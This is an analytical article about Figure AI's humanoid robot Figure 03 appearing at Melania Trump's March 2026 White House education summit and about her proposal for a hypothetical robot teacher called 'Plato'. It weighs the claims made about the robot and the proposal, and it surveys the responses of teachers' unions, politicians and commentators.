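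Few outsiders have published accounts of watching the robots work. One account is *What I Learned Watching a Humanoid Robot Do Laundry* (Perrigo, 2025), by a TIME correspondent who visited the company in the summer of 2025. It describes a robot that twice dropped a piece of clothing while loading a washing machine and could not pick it up. An engineer removed the cloth with a litter-picker. Perrigo concluded that the robots were less reliable than the company's videos might suggest, although he found its argument that they would improve with more data convincing.

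Figure 03 appears to have improved since its launch. At launch it could load a dishwasher, but a person had to start the wash and help if the robot dropped something. Chief executive Brett Adcock admitted then that the robot was "not there yet" for home use, eWeek's *Is Figure 03 the ‘Model T’ moment for robots?* reported. Three months later, in the January video, the robot started the dishwasher itself.

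The January announcement also showed four shorter tasks that depend on the new hands. The robot unscrewed a bottle cap, took a single pill from an organizer, pushed exactly 5 milliliters from a syringe and picked small metal parts out of a pile. The company had not previously shown a neural network that relied on the palm cameras and touch sensors, so these clips are its best evidence that the new hardware is useful. The company gave no success rates for these tasks either.

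About two weeks before the summit, the company released another video, in which the robot tidied a living room. It sprayed and wiped a surface, scooped toy blocks into a bin, threw a pillow onto a couch and used a remote control to turn off the television. Figure's *Helix 02 Living Room Tidy* attributes the new skills entirely to new training data, with no new algorithms. If that is right, the company could add many more chores without redesigning Helix, but it would need suitable examples of each. Figure again gave no success rates, and Folowosele (2026) noted in *Figure showcases Helix 02 powered humanoid robot cleaning a living room autonomously* that the company had not claimed the robot was ready to ship.

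### Speech, and what the design implies for teaching

Helix 02 takes in words but outputs only movements, so its description does not explain how Figure 03 holds a conversation or produced its greeting at the White House.

Figure's robots once handled speech using models from OpenAI, according to an earlier version of the company's website. In Figure's example, a person asks, "Can I have something to eat?" Software converts the question to text, and a model uses the text and the camera images to select a behavior the robot has already learned. The robot hands over an apple while a synthetic voice reads out a written reply.

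It is unclear how much of this arrangement survived. The Decoder reported that the company dropped OpenAI in 2025 to build its own models, but Rivière and Denain wrote in February 2026 that the company had connected its robots to OpenAI's models to help them track their progress through a task. Both accounts could be true if the company ended the partnership but remained a customer.

IBTimes UK's *Melania Trump Brings Humanoid Robot to White House* (2026) cited "technical briefs" from the robot's maker to claim that Figure 03 could read the sentiment of a room and adjust its delivery. The company's announcements of the robot, its battery and Helix describe no such ability, so the claim appears to be a mistake.

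Those announcements do not describe instruction, a curriculum or any way of reading a child's emotions either. The company built Figure 03 for chores. In a video interview accompanying Perrigo's article, the company describes a future robot that would also be a companion, with "very deep memory" and the ability to talk. The interview does not mention teaching. TechRadar's *The robots are here* found it unclear whether Figure 03 could fill an educational role.

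The company could probably turn the robot into a tutor of sorts by running a language model alongside Helix and connecting it to the speaker and microphone. The language model would choose the lesson and judge the child's answers, as it would on a tablet, while Helix moved the body. Someone would also have to build a way to record what the child had understood over months or years, whereas the dishwasher video shows Helix 02 keeping track of a task for four minutes.

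Physical skills suit the hardware better, and with enough recorded examples Helix could perhaps learn to tie a shoelace, much as it learned to wipe a table. But teaching a skill is different from performing it. A handwriting teacher has to watch a child's attempt, work out what is wrong with the grip and let the child try again. Helix learned from examples of people completing tasks, so the robot might finish a child's half-written word instead of letting the child try again.

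## The two-day summit and the robot's appearance

Figure 03 appeared only briefly, on the second day of the summit. The first day, Tuesday, March 24, 2026, was a working meeting at the State Department, and robots were not among its four topics.

### The State Department meeting

The delegates discussed education technology tools, AI in education, online safety and digital literacy, according to the White House's *First Lady Melania Trump Launches Fostering the Future Together*. The White House published these topics and the First Lady's opening remarks, but not what the delegates said or whether they agreed on anything. She greeted officials including Education Secretary Linda McMahon and Michael Kratsios, who had both spoken at the AI education meeting the previous September. She also greeted Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal rules on children's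 online privacy.

In the same remarks she named eight American technology companies, but not Figure AI: OpenAI, Palantir, xAI, Google, Meta, Adobe, Microsoft and Zoom. The State Department also hosted an exhibition, which she called a "tech expo" the next day, but the White House did not list the exhibits.

Some of these companies run services that a session on online safety would have to discuss, such as Meta's Instagram and OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Melania Trump brings an AI-powered robot to the White House*, Klein's report for CNN, describes the First Lady as saying that partnerships with companies like Meta and OpenAI would prioritize children's well-being. For a small country with little money for school software, an introduction to Google or Microsoft could be valuable. The companies got access to dozens of potential customers. The White House's announcements mention no teachers' union, parents'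 group or independent researcher who might have offered the delegates a second opinion.

She asked each member to commit to a further step, such as hosting a regional meeting, conducting a research study, forming new partnerships or working with another member in the same region. On the second day she repeated the appeal with a revised list, which included drafting laws to protect children, opening up access to technology for people who need help, and forming a committee.

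These commitments are loose. She set no deadline or budget in either speech, and a member could comply by forming a committee, even if it never met. The second day's list did not include the research study, the only request that might have produced evidence about whether the technology helps children.

### How many nations came

The White House counts 45 nations at the summit. The First Lady's prepared remarks for the first day list 43 guest nations, from Albania to the United Arab Emirates. Adding the United States makes 44, one short of the White House count. On the second day she said 45 guests had traveled there to represent their nations. That figure would exclude the United States, leaving two guest nations missing from the first day's list. They may have arrived late, or her speechwriters may have left them out.

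The list of 43 includes Aruba, a constituent country of the Kingdom of the Netherlands and not an independent state. It does not include South Korea, which had joined the coalition five months earlier. The White House described the guests as first spouses, but at least one, Princess Lalla Hasnaa of Morocco, is the king's sister. The coalition's rules admit equivalent representatives.

The small discrepancy does not affect the White House's claim that this was the largest international gathering a First Lady had hosted there. Nancy Reagan's drug summit drew seventeen other first ladies.

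### The walk into the East Room

The robot's appearance opened the second day, March 25. The Associated Press' *Melania Trump Shares the Spotlight With a Robot at White House* (2026) describes the First Lady and the robot walking slowly side by side along a red carpet from the far end of the hallway that leads to the East Room. She stopped just before the entrance, and the robot went on alone, walked around the panelists' table and stood in the center of the room.

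The video shows that the entrance was a little awkward. TechRadar noticed that the robot crossed directly in front of the First Lady, whose smile faded, and then marched into the room ahead of her. She seemed ready to speak when the robot came into view in front of the dais.

The robot stood silent for a moment, then spoke in a female voice. The Associated Press interpreted the pause as the robot scanning the audience, though an onlooker couldn't tell whether it was using its cameras or waiting for a cue. In the Associated Press transcription, the English part of the speech is four sentences, totaling 57 words, followed by the word "Welcome". The robot thanked the First Lady for the invitation and called it an honor to be at the coalition's inaugural meeting. It introduced itself as "Figure 03, a humanoid built for the United States of America", and said it was grateful to be part of a "historic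 movement to empower children with technology and education".

It then waved and gave similar greetings in ten other languages. The Washington Examiner's *‘Figure 03’ AI robot joins Melania Trump at White House summit* lists all eleven:

- English
- Bengali
- Spanish
- French
- Portuguese
- Arabic
- Japanese
- Hebrew
- Slovene
- Ukrainian
- Georgian

The Washington Examiner seems to be the only news outlet that listed the languages. It wrongly placed the second day at the State Department, so its list may also contain errors. But the number of languages matches other reports, and most of them fit the guests. Bangladesh, Israel, Ukraine and Georgia had all sent representatives, and Slovene is the First Lady's native language. Japanese is harder to explain, because Japan was not among the 43 countries she had named the day before.

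Gizmodo's *Was This Really the First Humanoid Robot at the White House?* reported that the robot welcomed the dignitaries "in their respective languages", but that can be true of only some of them. The list of languages doesn't include Polish, for instance, although Poland's first lady was one of the guests closest to Melania Trump.

After the greetings, the robot thanked everyone and went back down the red carpet. In the video, it walks out of frame, reappears behind the dais and passes behind the guests on its way out. Klein described its movement as successful but stiff, and its pronunciation as perfect. The guests stood in silence and took photographs. Klein suggested they may have been relieved that nothing went badly wrong, since a Russian-made humanoid had recently stumbled and fallen in front of a crowd at a technology event in Moscow.

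### After the robot left

*Enter Melania Trump, escorted by humanoid robot* (Superville, 2026) reports that the First Lady thanked the robot for joining her. She then gave her keynote, in which she introduced the imaginary teacher "Plato".

CNN reported that the First Lady spent only seven minutes in the room for her introductory remarks at the summit. She left before a panel discussion on AI in education and skipped the networking she had urged the other spouses to do. CNN's report does not make clear whether this was on Tuesday or Wednesday, but The Washington Examiner reported that she closed Wednesday's meeting, which suggests it was Tuesday.

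At the White House on Wednesday, officials from nine countries presented national strategies for bringing technology into their school systems. The White House named only five of them: the United States, France, Poland, the United Arab Emirates and Morocco. The other four were probably Kosovo, Sierra Leone, Panama and Malawi, since an Associated Press photograph shows the First Lady with guests from those countries and the four foreign countries the White House named.

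The White House published the First Lady's full speech but only a one-sentence summary of the nine strategies, so outsiders can learn much more about the robot's visit than about any country's plans for its schools.

### How the robot was run

SFist's *Bay Area Company Sends First Humanoid Robot to the White House* (2026) quotes Brett Adcock's post about the event, which included the words "as always fully autonomous". His statement is the main public evidence about who or what controlled the robot. If it is accurate, nobody was teleoperating the robot. No independent observer appears to have confirmed it, and neither the Associated Press nor CNN reported how the robot was controlled.

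The claim is plausible. Figure AI had announced six months earlier that its robots could walk to a named place on a spoken command, and a flat, carpeted hallway is a much easier setting than a kitchen. *First-Ever Full Tour of Figure's Humanoid HQ*, by Sourcery, describes a visit about a week after the summit in which the interviewer pushed one of the robots as hard as possible. It stayed upright, so balancing on a carpet should be no trouble.

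Some caution is also warranted because Adcock has been accused of exaggeration before. Del Rey (2025) reported in *Fortune* that BMW contradicted his account of a "fleet" of Figure robots at its factory.

Even if the claim is true, Adcock's phrase "fully autonomous" could describe very different abilities. A robot can keep its balance and place its own feet while following a route that engineers mapped the day before, and it can start walking when someone presses a button. Many engineers would call that autonomous because nobody is steering, but it would be a much smaller achievement than finding a way through an unfamiliar room full of people.

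It is not known whether anyone rehearsed the walk. The robot cut across the First Lady's path, which might suggest that the two had not practiced together, but it also reached its place, faced the audience and left without visible help.

Neither Figure AI nor the White House appears to have said whether the robot's speech was scripted or who wrote it. The robot named its host, the coalition and the occasion, so someone must at least have supplied those facts. A language model could have composed the speech from them, or a person could have written all of it for a synthetic voice to read.

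Figure AI's robots can apparently do more than recite, since Sourcery describes robots in the company's lobby that greet visitors and hold conversations with them. But no report describes anyone asking the robot a question at the White House, so the event gave no evidence about whether it can respond to what a student has just said, which is the ability a teacher needs most.

Adcock gave Sourcery few details about how the visit worked. He said "We got a call" asking the company to be the first to put humanoids in the White House, but did not say who had called. He referred to "robots", so the company may have sent more than one, though the news reports describe only one. Adcock said a robot in the lobby wearing an American flag patch had been part of the White House deployment.

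Later in the tour, as Adcock and the interviewer watched a robot tidy a mock living room, the interviewer mentioned rumors of teleoperation. Adcock replied, "For sure, not teleoperated", apparently referring to that robot rather than making a second statement about the White House.

### Three claims to be first

Adcock, the First Lady and the White House each described the visit as a first, and their claims are not equally strong.

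Adcock made the broadest claim, writing that Figure 03 had made history as "the first humanoid robot in the White House". Gizmodo checked this against earlier meetings between presidents and robots.

| President | Year | Robot | Where they met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | 1987 | Omnibot 2000, a wheeled toy robot made by Tomy | Purdue University, Indiana |
| George W. Bush | 2005 | Albert HUBO, a humanoid with a lifelike head of Albert Einstein | Asia-Pacific summit in Busan, South Korea |
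| Barack Obama | 2014 | ASIMO, Honda's walking humanoid | Science museum in Tokyo |
| Barack Obama | 2015 | Telepresence robot through which the disability advocate Alice Wong attended | The White House |

Albert HUBO and ASIMO, the two robots that most clearly count as humanoids, met presidents in Asia. The telepresence robot entered the White House, but it was essentially a screen on a long neck with a wheeled base, and hardly anyone would call it humanoid.

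Reagan's Omnibot is the strongest other candidate for the first humanoid robot at the White House. Purdue gave it to him with a university hat, and by 2016 it was on display at his presidential library in California. Gizmodo found no evidence that he took it to the White House, but if he did, it arrived almost 40 years before Figure 03. The Omnibot has a head and arms but rolls on wheels, so it would be a humanoid under some definitions and only a "semi-humanoid" under others.

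Gizmodo concluded that Adcock's claim was plausible, which seems right. The claim is hard to confirm, because a search through presidents' best-known encounters with robots would miss a humanoid that a visitor or exhibitor once brought in. Gizmodo asked the White House Historical Association, a private nonprofit, for an expert opinion. As of May 8, 2026, more than six weeks later, Gizmodo's article showed no reply.

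The First Lady claimed much less than Adcock. She told the robot, "you are my first American-made humanoid guest in the White House". This covers only her own guests, and only American-made ones, so it would be true even if Reagan's Omnibot had been in the White House before. TechRadar misquoted "my first" as "the first", which made her claim nearly as broad as Adcock's, and reported that she had confirmed the robot's place in history.

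The White House claimed that "such technology" had never before been formally presented to international leaders in a diplomatic setting at the White House. That follows if Adcock is right that no humanoid had entered the building before, but it could be true even if he is wrong about the Omnibot, because a president's souvenir would not count as a formal presentation to foreign guests.

That claim is heavily qualified, however. Humanoids had already met national leaders elsewhere, including at the 2005 summit in Busan, so the White House setting was the main novelty. Most of the "international leaders" were leaders' spouses. The First Lady had made a similar boast in her speech the day before, with conditions that few if any other events would meet. She said that never before had so many "tech visionaries" stood before so large a global audience of leaders at the State Department and the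 White House over two days.

Figure 03 was not yet for sale when it appeared at the summit, so the presentation was not a product launch. TechRadar noted this, and Sourcery's account of its visit a week later agrees, although SFist reported that people could buy the robot for around $25,000.

### What "American-made" covers

Both the First Lady and the White House called Figure 03 American-made, and the White House used "American-Built" in the headline of its announcement. The First Lady devoted part of her keynote to America's economic lead, so a humanoid made in China would have suited the occasion badly. Figure AI competes with several Chinese companies, as well as with Tesla and Boston Dynamics.

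Figure AI assembles the robot in the United States, at its BotQ factory in San Jose, California. Sourcery toured the factory, where workers put together the heads, arms, legs, hands, torsos and batteries, and reported that the company designs and builds nearly all of these parts itself.

Parts that Figure AI builds in-house can still contain components from other companies. The company assembles its own battery packs and built a custom machine to test the individual cells, but Sourcery does not report who makes the cells. It is also unclear who makes the magnets in the robot's roughly 40 motors and the chips in its computers. Figure AI relies on a global network of suppliers, and TechRadar pointed out that nobody had thoroughly documented where the components come from.

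The Federal Trade Commission allows an unqualified "Made in USA" claim in advertising and on labels only for products made "all or virtually all" in the country, including their parts. A company whose product contains more foreign parts can still use "Assembled in USA" if the main assembly takes place there and is substantial. These rules did not apply to the First Lady's remark because she was not advertising the robot. Based on public evidence, Figure 03 probably qualifies as "Assembled in USA", but nobody outside the company can tell whether it qualifies as "Made in USA".

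Reports differ on what the robot said about its origin. In both Associated Press reports, it described itself as built "for" the United States, while the Washington Examiner and OODA Loop's *Meet Figure AI* quote it as saying "in" the United States. If the Associated Press transcribed the word correctly, the robot did not say where Figure AI had built it.

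## The proposal for a humanoid teacher called "Plato"

Melania Trump gave her keynote on March 25 after the robot had left the room, and only about 120 words of it were about "Plato". The White House summarized the speech as three "pillars": using AI to personalize learning, "the emergence of humanoid educators as at-home tools for students", and technology and education as a driver of the American economy.

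Melania Trump began the passage about Plato with the word "Imagine" and announced no product, budget or pilot. She said that AI would move from phones into humanoids "very soon", but did not say when one might teach a child, or that Figure 03 would do it. *Robot joins Melania Trump at White House event to tout AI teachers*, a Reuters report published by KSL, called the teacher "hypothetical".

### What "Plato" would have to do

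The passage makes several separate claims, and some are much easier to believe than others.

She first said that access to literature, science, art, philosophy, mathematics and history was "now instantaneous", and that humanity's "entire corpus of information" was available at home. The second claim is false if taken literally, because many of the world's books and archives have never been scanned, and publishers charge for access to others. A child with an internet connection can reach far more than a school library holds, but that has been true for years and doesn't depend on robots.

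"Plato" would also have to give correct answers. In November 2026 Melania Trump said on Fox Business that people should be vigilant and "not believe everything" that AI systems tell them (Giella, 2026, *Melania Trump details "super intelligence" initiative for American students*). An adult can follow that advice by checking another source, but a seven-year-old learning fractions from a machine knows too little to tell which answers to doubt.

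The next claim is that "Plato" would adapt in real time to a student's pace, prior knowledge "and even emotional state". Pace is the easiest of these to adapt to, since software can time a child's answers and count mistakes. Adapting to prior knowledge requires asking questions that reveal what the child has misunderstood and keeping a record for years. The program behind the Keepon experiment did this for one kind of grid puzzle, but "Plato" would have to do it for six broad subjects.

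Emotional state is even harder, because the robot would have to infer a feeling from a face or voice and then choose a sensible response. A frown can mean different things. A good teacher would explain again if the child was confused, keep quiet if the child was concentrating, and perhaps stop the lesson if the child had just quarreled with a sister.

She also said that "Plato" would be "always patient, and always available". Patience is probably the safest claim in the speech, because software does not get tired or lose its temper. Availability depends on the hardware. Figure 03 has to stop and recharge, though Figure says it can dock by itself. Three children in a household would presumably have to share one robot. A tablet comes closer to being always available, partly because a child can carry it outside the home.

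The boldest claim is that children will "predictably" develop "deeper critical thinking and independent reasoning abilities". That quotation follows the published text, while CBS News' *Melania Trump pitches robots as potential educators for American schoolchildren* (2026) has "deep" instead of "deeper". "Deeper" implies a comparison, but Melania Trump did not say with what, and she cited no evidence for the claim.

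Testing the prediction would require two groups of children, one taught by "Plato" and one taught the same material in another way. Both groups would then attempt a kind of reasoning problem that neither had practiced. Better scores on familiar exercises would not be enough. The gain in the Sierra Leone trial, for example, was in mathematics, which doesn't show whether the students became more independent thinkers.

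A National Association of Scholars essay in Minding the Campus' *Melania Trump Presents AI-Powered Educators at White House Summit* (2026) disputes the prediction, partly because children who improve at an educational game often fail to apply the skill in other settings, such as standardized tests. This is a serious problem for any tutoring software.

The essay's other, less convincing argument is that AI cannot teach a child to think because it works from statistical patterns and lacks genuine thought. People learn to reason from logic textbooks, which don't think at all. Whether a child learns to think probably depends more on how much of the reasoning "Plato" would leave to the child. Melania Trump did not explain the name, but in the philosopher Plato's dialogues, Socrates teaches largely by asking questions, which would be a good model.

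She said the "biproduct" would be more time for friends, sports and "interests beyond school". Children would gain free time only if "Plato" reduced the time they spent at school or on homework. She did not propose a shorter school day, and finishing homework faster could save a child with an hour of homework at most an hour. Lessons with "Plato" after a normal school day would leave children with less free time.

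She said that optimism about technology needed to be balanced with caution and that children's safety was "always paramount". She did not name a test that "Plato" would have to pass before entering a home, or say who could block it if it failed. A few sentences later, she praised Meta, among other companies, as "best-in-class". CBS News reported that within hours of her remarks, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for products that led to harmful and addictive behavior by young users.

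### The argument for a human shape

Melania Trump justified giving the teacher a body with an argument about humanoid robots in general. "Since our environment is designed for people", she said, humanoids are "uniquely suited" to move and work in it.

This is a standard argument in the robotics industry. Stairs, door handles and washing machines suit human bodies, so a robot with legs and hands could use them without anyone rebuilding the house. New Atlas lists the ability to work in human environments and with machines made for people among the main advantages of a humanoid. Brett Adcock makes the same case for Figure's robots, contrasting millions of specialized machines with "one humanoid robot with a general interface" in a passage Brooks quotes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*.

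Rodney Brooks built humanoids at MIT for years and now has a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he is both an expert and a competitor. He writes that the case for humanoids depends entirely on their being able to do any manual task a person can, which requires hands about as good as a person's. In September 2025 he thought this was decades away. Figure's dishwasher video, released four months later, suggests he may have been too pessimistic about some chores.

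The argument works for chores because the physical surroundings make them difficult. To do the laundry, a robot has to get to the machine, open the door and handle the clothes. Teaching history or philosophy is difficult mostly because the teacher has to choose an explanation, ask a useful question and understand the reply, none of which requires climbing stairs. A tablet, designed for human hands and eyes, also fits a world designed for people.

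"Uniquely" is too strong even for housework. Brooks expects that many future robots will have wheels and simple grippers, and that people will still call them humanoids. He also says that a robot must be full-sized to do everything a person does around the house, and that a robot twice as tall falls with roughly eight times as much energy. He advises people to stay at least three meters from a full-size walking robot. That distance would make a reading lesson awkward, and Melania Trump walked much closer than that to Figure 03.

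Figure's stated aims also suit chores better than lessons. The company says its robots will "eliminate the need for unsafe and undesirable jobs", and schools have some of these. A former high school teacher, commenting under the essay in Minding the Campus, would gladly have handed hallway patrol and cafeteria supervision to a robot to prepare for the next class. This work would make good use of the robot's ability to walk and leave the teaching to a person.

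There is a good argument for giving Plato a body, though Melania Trump gave a different one. Young children learn a lot with their hands, and a robot with human-shaped hands could show them a movement in person. It could also look at a child's work on the kitchen table without anyone having to photograph it.

A robot might also be good company. In *Melania and the PlatoBot*, Jacobs cites a New York Times report of a study in which children were less anxious reading to a robot than to a human teacher. In other studies, children formed social bonds with robots while practicing handwriting or doing puzzles. Jacobs adds that reading to a dog also relieves anxiety, which suggests that children may benefit from a listener that doesn't judge them, but not that the listener should look human. The reading study compared the robot with a teacher, so it doesn't show whether a tablet would have been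 just as calming. Across the studies that compared robots with screens, the robots' average advantage was small.

The most practical reply is that a family that had already bought a humanoid to do the laundry could add a tutor for little more than the price of the software. The body would then be worth using even if it added only a slight benefit. This makes "Plato" more plausible as a feature of a household robot than as a separate product, but the robot would first have to be good at housework. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* judged humanoids "still far from being a general-purpose household helper".

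### The economic argument

Melania Trump's speech covered the economy almost as much as "Plato". She said America had to make its children "the most technologically fluent and highly educated generation in the world". She said this would secure "long-term economic superiority", which would expand GDP, attract global investment and give the country control of intellectual property, which she called "arguably, the most important asset in the future".

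Better-educated workers plausibly make a country richer, although a child who was eight at the time of the summit would not start work until the mid-2030s at the earliest. The claim that robot teachers would make children fluent in technology is weaker, because a child may learn a lot of history from a humanoid without learning how the robot works. The economic argument better supports teaching children about AI, as the Presidential AI Challenge tries to do, than using robot teachers.

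Intellectual property belongs mostly to the companies and people who create it, so a nation does not directly control it. If millions of American children used "Plato", the owners of the robot's patents and software would benefit most immediately.

The argument was also odd to put to a room full of foreign guests. She told them that the coalition rested on the theory that AI would eventually end up "lifting all economies", and that their children had to be ready to "ascend" in a world where the technology might "rebalance power". Then she promised superiority for the United States. Even if all economies grow, they can't all be superior, and the coalition was offering its members the same kinds of tools that were supposed to put America ahead.

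She divided the work among business, which "delivers innovation", government, which "creates scale", and capital markets, which would pay for distribution. "Although academia is interesting, business is compelling", she said. She gave no one the job of finding out whether children learn more with robot teachers before government expands their use.

### Home or classroom

Many people understood the speech as a plan to replace schoolteachers. The American Federation of Teachers said the First Lady had "launched an initiative to replace human teachers" with AI-powered robots, and its president, Randi Weingarten, replied that there was no substitute for teachers. Salon (2026) called it "a GOP proposal to replace human teachers with robots", and the headline of Raw Story's *Melania Trump proposes resurrecting 'Plato' as 'humanoid' robot* (2026) ends with "to replace teachers". CNN reported that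 the First Lady wanted products like Figure 03 to become "permanent fixtures in American classrooms", but did not mention replacement.

The published text does not contain the words "teacher" or "classroom". Melania Trump said "Plato" would offer information "in the comfort of your home", and the White House summary calls humanoid educators "at-home tools". She also referred to "interests beyond school", so she seems to assume that children will still go to school. CBS News described educators for children "in their homes", and Giella summarized the idea in much the same way eight months later.

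Some evidence supports reading the proposal as one for classroom teachers. Melania Trump called "Plato" an "educator", a common word for a schoolteacher, and gave it most of an academic curriculum. The setting also encouraged that reading. The Washington Times (2026) lists AI in classrooms among the topics of the previous day's session, officials had come to present plans for their school systems, and KSL noted that Education Secretary Linda McMahon was smiling in the front row.

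Judging by the text alone, Melania Trump was clearly describing a teacher for the home. She did not propose replacing schoolteachers, and the AFT was wrong to say that she had launched an initiative to do so. But she didn't say what teachers would do once every child had an expert in all subjects at home, or whether "Plato" would follow the school's lessons or set its own. One sentence describing it as a supplement to school would have removed most of the doubt. That sentence should have been easy to write, since the coalition's own web page already described AI tutoring tools as a support for teachers.

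### The case for the idea

The best argument for "Plato" is that most children get little individual attention. A teacher with 25 students and a 50-minute lesson can give each of them at most two minutes. Human tutoring greatly improves learning on average, but most families can't afford much of it. A machine that gave every child even a mediocre version of a private tutor could do a lot of good.

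The argument is stronger where no good teacher is available. If a rural school can't hire a physics teacher, its students may have to choose between learning physics from a machine and not learning it at all. The same is true of children who are too ill to attend school or whose schools have closed because of war (Ukraine was represented at the summit). "Plato" could help these children without matching a human teacher, as long as it was reasonably safe and better than nothing.

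Weingarten unintentionally gave some support for this in a Fortune essay (2026) opposing the idea. She wrote that teachers spend their own money on classroom libraries because students have no books at home. Those students have the most to gain from having a tutor and a library there. She also argued that children need to learn to question and to meet people unlike themselves, which a robot at home would do little to help with.

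These are all reasons to give children an AI tutor, and they apply just as well to a tutor on a cheap tablet. Putting the tutor in a robot makes it harder to provide to the children who need it most. Figure 03 had no official price at the time of the summit, but at the $25,000 that SFist reported, one robot would cost as much as 100 tablets at $250 each. The first families to own a household humanoid will probably have plenty of books, and many could hire a tutor.

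## How teachers, politicians and commentators responded

The presidents of the two largest American teachers' unions condemned Melania Trump's proposal on March 26, the day after her speech. Both warned against replacing teachers, which she had not proposed, and within ten days she published a denial. The dispute soon widened from a hypothetical robot teacher to AI in schools generally, with which teachers had much more experience.

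The robot also attracted a lot of ridicule. Salon's *Why MAGA fears human teachers* mentions jokes that Figure 03 was a step up from Melania Trump's husband, and The Atlantic published a satirical account of a day in Plato's classroom.

### Relationships between teachers and children

Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), spoke of the "daily magic" between educators and students. Becky Pringle, president of the National Education Association (NEA, 2026), said human connection was "at the heart of teaching and learning."

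In her May 6 Fortune essay, *Melania Trump’s robot reveals what this administration really thinks of children* (2026), Weingarten described a teacher in Minnesota who keeps a beanbag chair at the back of her classroom because one of her students is homeless and sometimes needs a safe place to rest. She also described a teacher in Kansas who steps into the hallway with a 10-year-old to help him calm down before he rejoins the class. The Minnesota example is especially relevant to the proposal because a homeless student could not keep "Plato" at home.

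The best reply came from Melania Trump, in a post on X on March 27. She asked whether technology shouldn't help students work on their weaknesses at home "if private tutoring isn't an option", according to East Wing Magazine's *Teachers’ Union Leader Rebukes Melania Trump’s AI Advocacy*. A child stuck on homework in the evening usually has no teacher available, so a tutor wouldn't be replacing one. Weingarten's examples show that a robot could not do a teacher's whole job, but a tutor doesn't have to. This defends ordinary tutoring software better than it defends "Plato", because the First Lady had promised that "Plato" would respond to a child's emotions, and responding to emotions is much of what the teacher in Kansas was doing.

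Maeve Adams, who directs the first-year writing program at Lehman College in New York, told Salon that students learn critical thinking to persuade other people, and that it is "an essentially social activity" in which they are responsible to those people. A student knows that a machine has no needs or feelings, so arguing with one carries no such responsibility. This is a good reason not to let a child learn only from a machine, but a weaker objection to a child practicing an argument with an AI tutor in the evening and defending it in front of classmates the next day.

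Some conservatives shared the unions' concern. The National Association of Scholars essay in Minding the Campus argues that relationships hold society together and that young people need practice at them, which schools are well placed to provide. It cites a finding that one in five high school students uses AI for emotional or romantic engagement. That finding is about chatbots students chose as companions, so a mathematics tutor might not have the same effect.

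### Screens

Weingarten also said the proposal would worsen the harm screens do, especially to young people, and that Congress and the President should set limits instead of leaving the matter to courts and juries. In the week of the summit, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for endangering young people, as Common Dreams (2026) reported, and the Los Angeles jury reached its verdict against Meta and YouTube.

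According to the essay in Minding the Campus, scores on 21 national exams rose from 1994 until some point between 2012 and 2015, then fell as screens became common in classrooms. The essay also says that students who use little or no classroom technology typically score highest.

However, "Plato" would not be a screen. A child could talk to it while looking at a book or a worksheet, so parents who worry about screens might prefer it to a tablet. The two verdicts were about social media, which has a different purpose from a tutor. Teenagers also acquired smartphones during the years when test scores fell, so something other than classroom devices may have caused the decline.

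None of this makes a talking robot safe. A child can become attached to a chatbot, or believe something false that it says, without looking at a screen. Weingarten's objection would have been stronger if she had focused on conversation with AI.

### Technology companies

The unions' angriest criticism was about money. Weingarten said the event proved only that the administration cared about "lining the pockets of Big Tech billionaires". Pringle pointed out that on the day of the speech, President Trump had named Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Jensen Huang of Nvidia to a new AI advisory panel. Nvidia is also an investor in Figure AI, which Pringle did not mention. She wanted educators to lead decisions about technology in schools.

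In her Fortune essay, Weingarten went much further, accusing the administration of wanting to turn public education into a source of revenue and create "a docile generation". Amanda Marcotte similarly wrote in Salon that the right hopes to teach children basic skills without the analytical skills that lead to independent thought. Neither offers evidence that the First Lady wants obedient children, and in January she told children never to surrender their thinking to AI.

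The commercial part of the argument is better supported. Meta provided an "AI-Creation station" for the White House Easter Egg Roll on April 6, according to East Wing Magazine's *Melania Trump Defends Her Stance on AI and Education*. Later that month, the First Lady hosted an event where students explored British landmarks with Meta's virtual reality headsets and AI-powered glasses, according to Miller's (2026) Fox News article *Melania Trump embraces AI education initiative in White House tech push*. These events gave Meta favorable publicity with children shortly after two juries ruled against it.

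However, a company can make money from something useful, as textbook publishers do, and the AFT had itself taken money from the AI industry. In July 2025 the union and its New York City affiliate founded the National Academy for AI Instruction with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Education International's *Union-powered National Academy for AI Instruction* (2025) describes a plan to train 400,000 educators over five years, about a tenth of the country's teachers. The teachers would also help design AI tools and give developers feedback. The First Lady named Microsoft and OpenAI, among other companies, at her summit.

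Weingarten had defended the partnership when it began. "We're choosing the GPS system, not the driverless car", she said, meaning that AI would guide teachers but they would stay in control. The distinction is fair, because the academy trains adults while "Plato" would teach children directly. But it only addresses who controls the technology. Where money was concerned, the union was in a weak position to treat a company's involvement as proof of bad faith.

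### Politicians

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, replied on social media on March 27, "Call me a radical, but NO". He said the country should attract the best and brightest into teaching and pay them decent wages. According to Common Dreams, the office of Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, where Figure AI is based, also rejected the idea of robot teachers.

Sanders was responding to a proposal to replace schoolteachers, but paying teachers more is compatible with having a robot tutor at home. His argument would be much stronger if public money for robots came out of school budgets, but the First Lady had announced no such spending.

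In April, Sanders, Weingarten and Pringle appeared at a labor event on Capitol Hill, where the robot served as an example in a larger campaign about AI and jobs. Sanders called for a moratorium on data centers. Weingarten referred to the First Lady's appearance and said human beings had to be in charge of society, "not a robot, and not a chatbot", the AFT reported.

No prominent elected Republican seems to have publicly backed or attacked the idea of a humanoid teacher in these weeks. Education Secretary Linda McMahon said on Fox Business that "they're not replacing teachers", but she was talking about Alpha School, an expensive private school where children learn from AI software while adults act as "guides". According to internal documents leaked to the news site 404 Media and cited by Salon, the goal was to have "no humans in the loop".

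Alpha School's account is less alarming but does not fully support McMahon. Its article *The Future of School Is More Human, Not Less* predicts that future classrooms will have no teachers "in the traditional sense", although the writer also believes that teachers will never be replaced. Both statements can be true only if a guide counts as a teacher. The article relies on a 1984 experiment in which the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported a gain of two standard deviations from one-to-one tutoring. Bloom's tutors were people, and the OECD chapter gives a much lower average gain for human tutoring.

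### What Melania Trump said she meant

Melania Trump's post on X repeated much of her speech, with some changes. She had said in the speech that children taught by "Plato" would "predictably" develop deeper critical thinking, but in the post she wrote that they "can" develop it "by using AI as a tool". To show that teachers were already embracing AI, she cited the 2,700 schools that took part in her online workshop in January, though taking part is weak evidence that a school wants AI to do any teaching.

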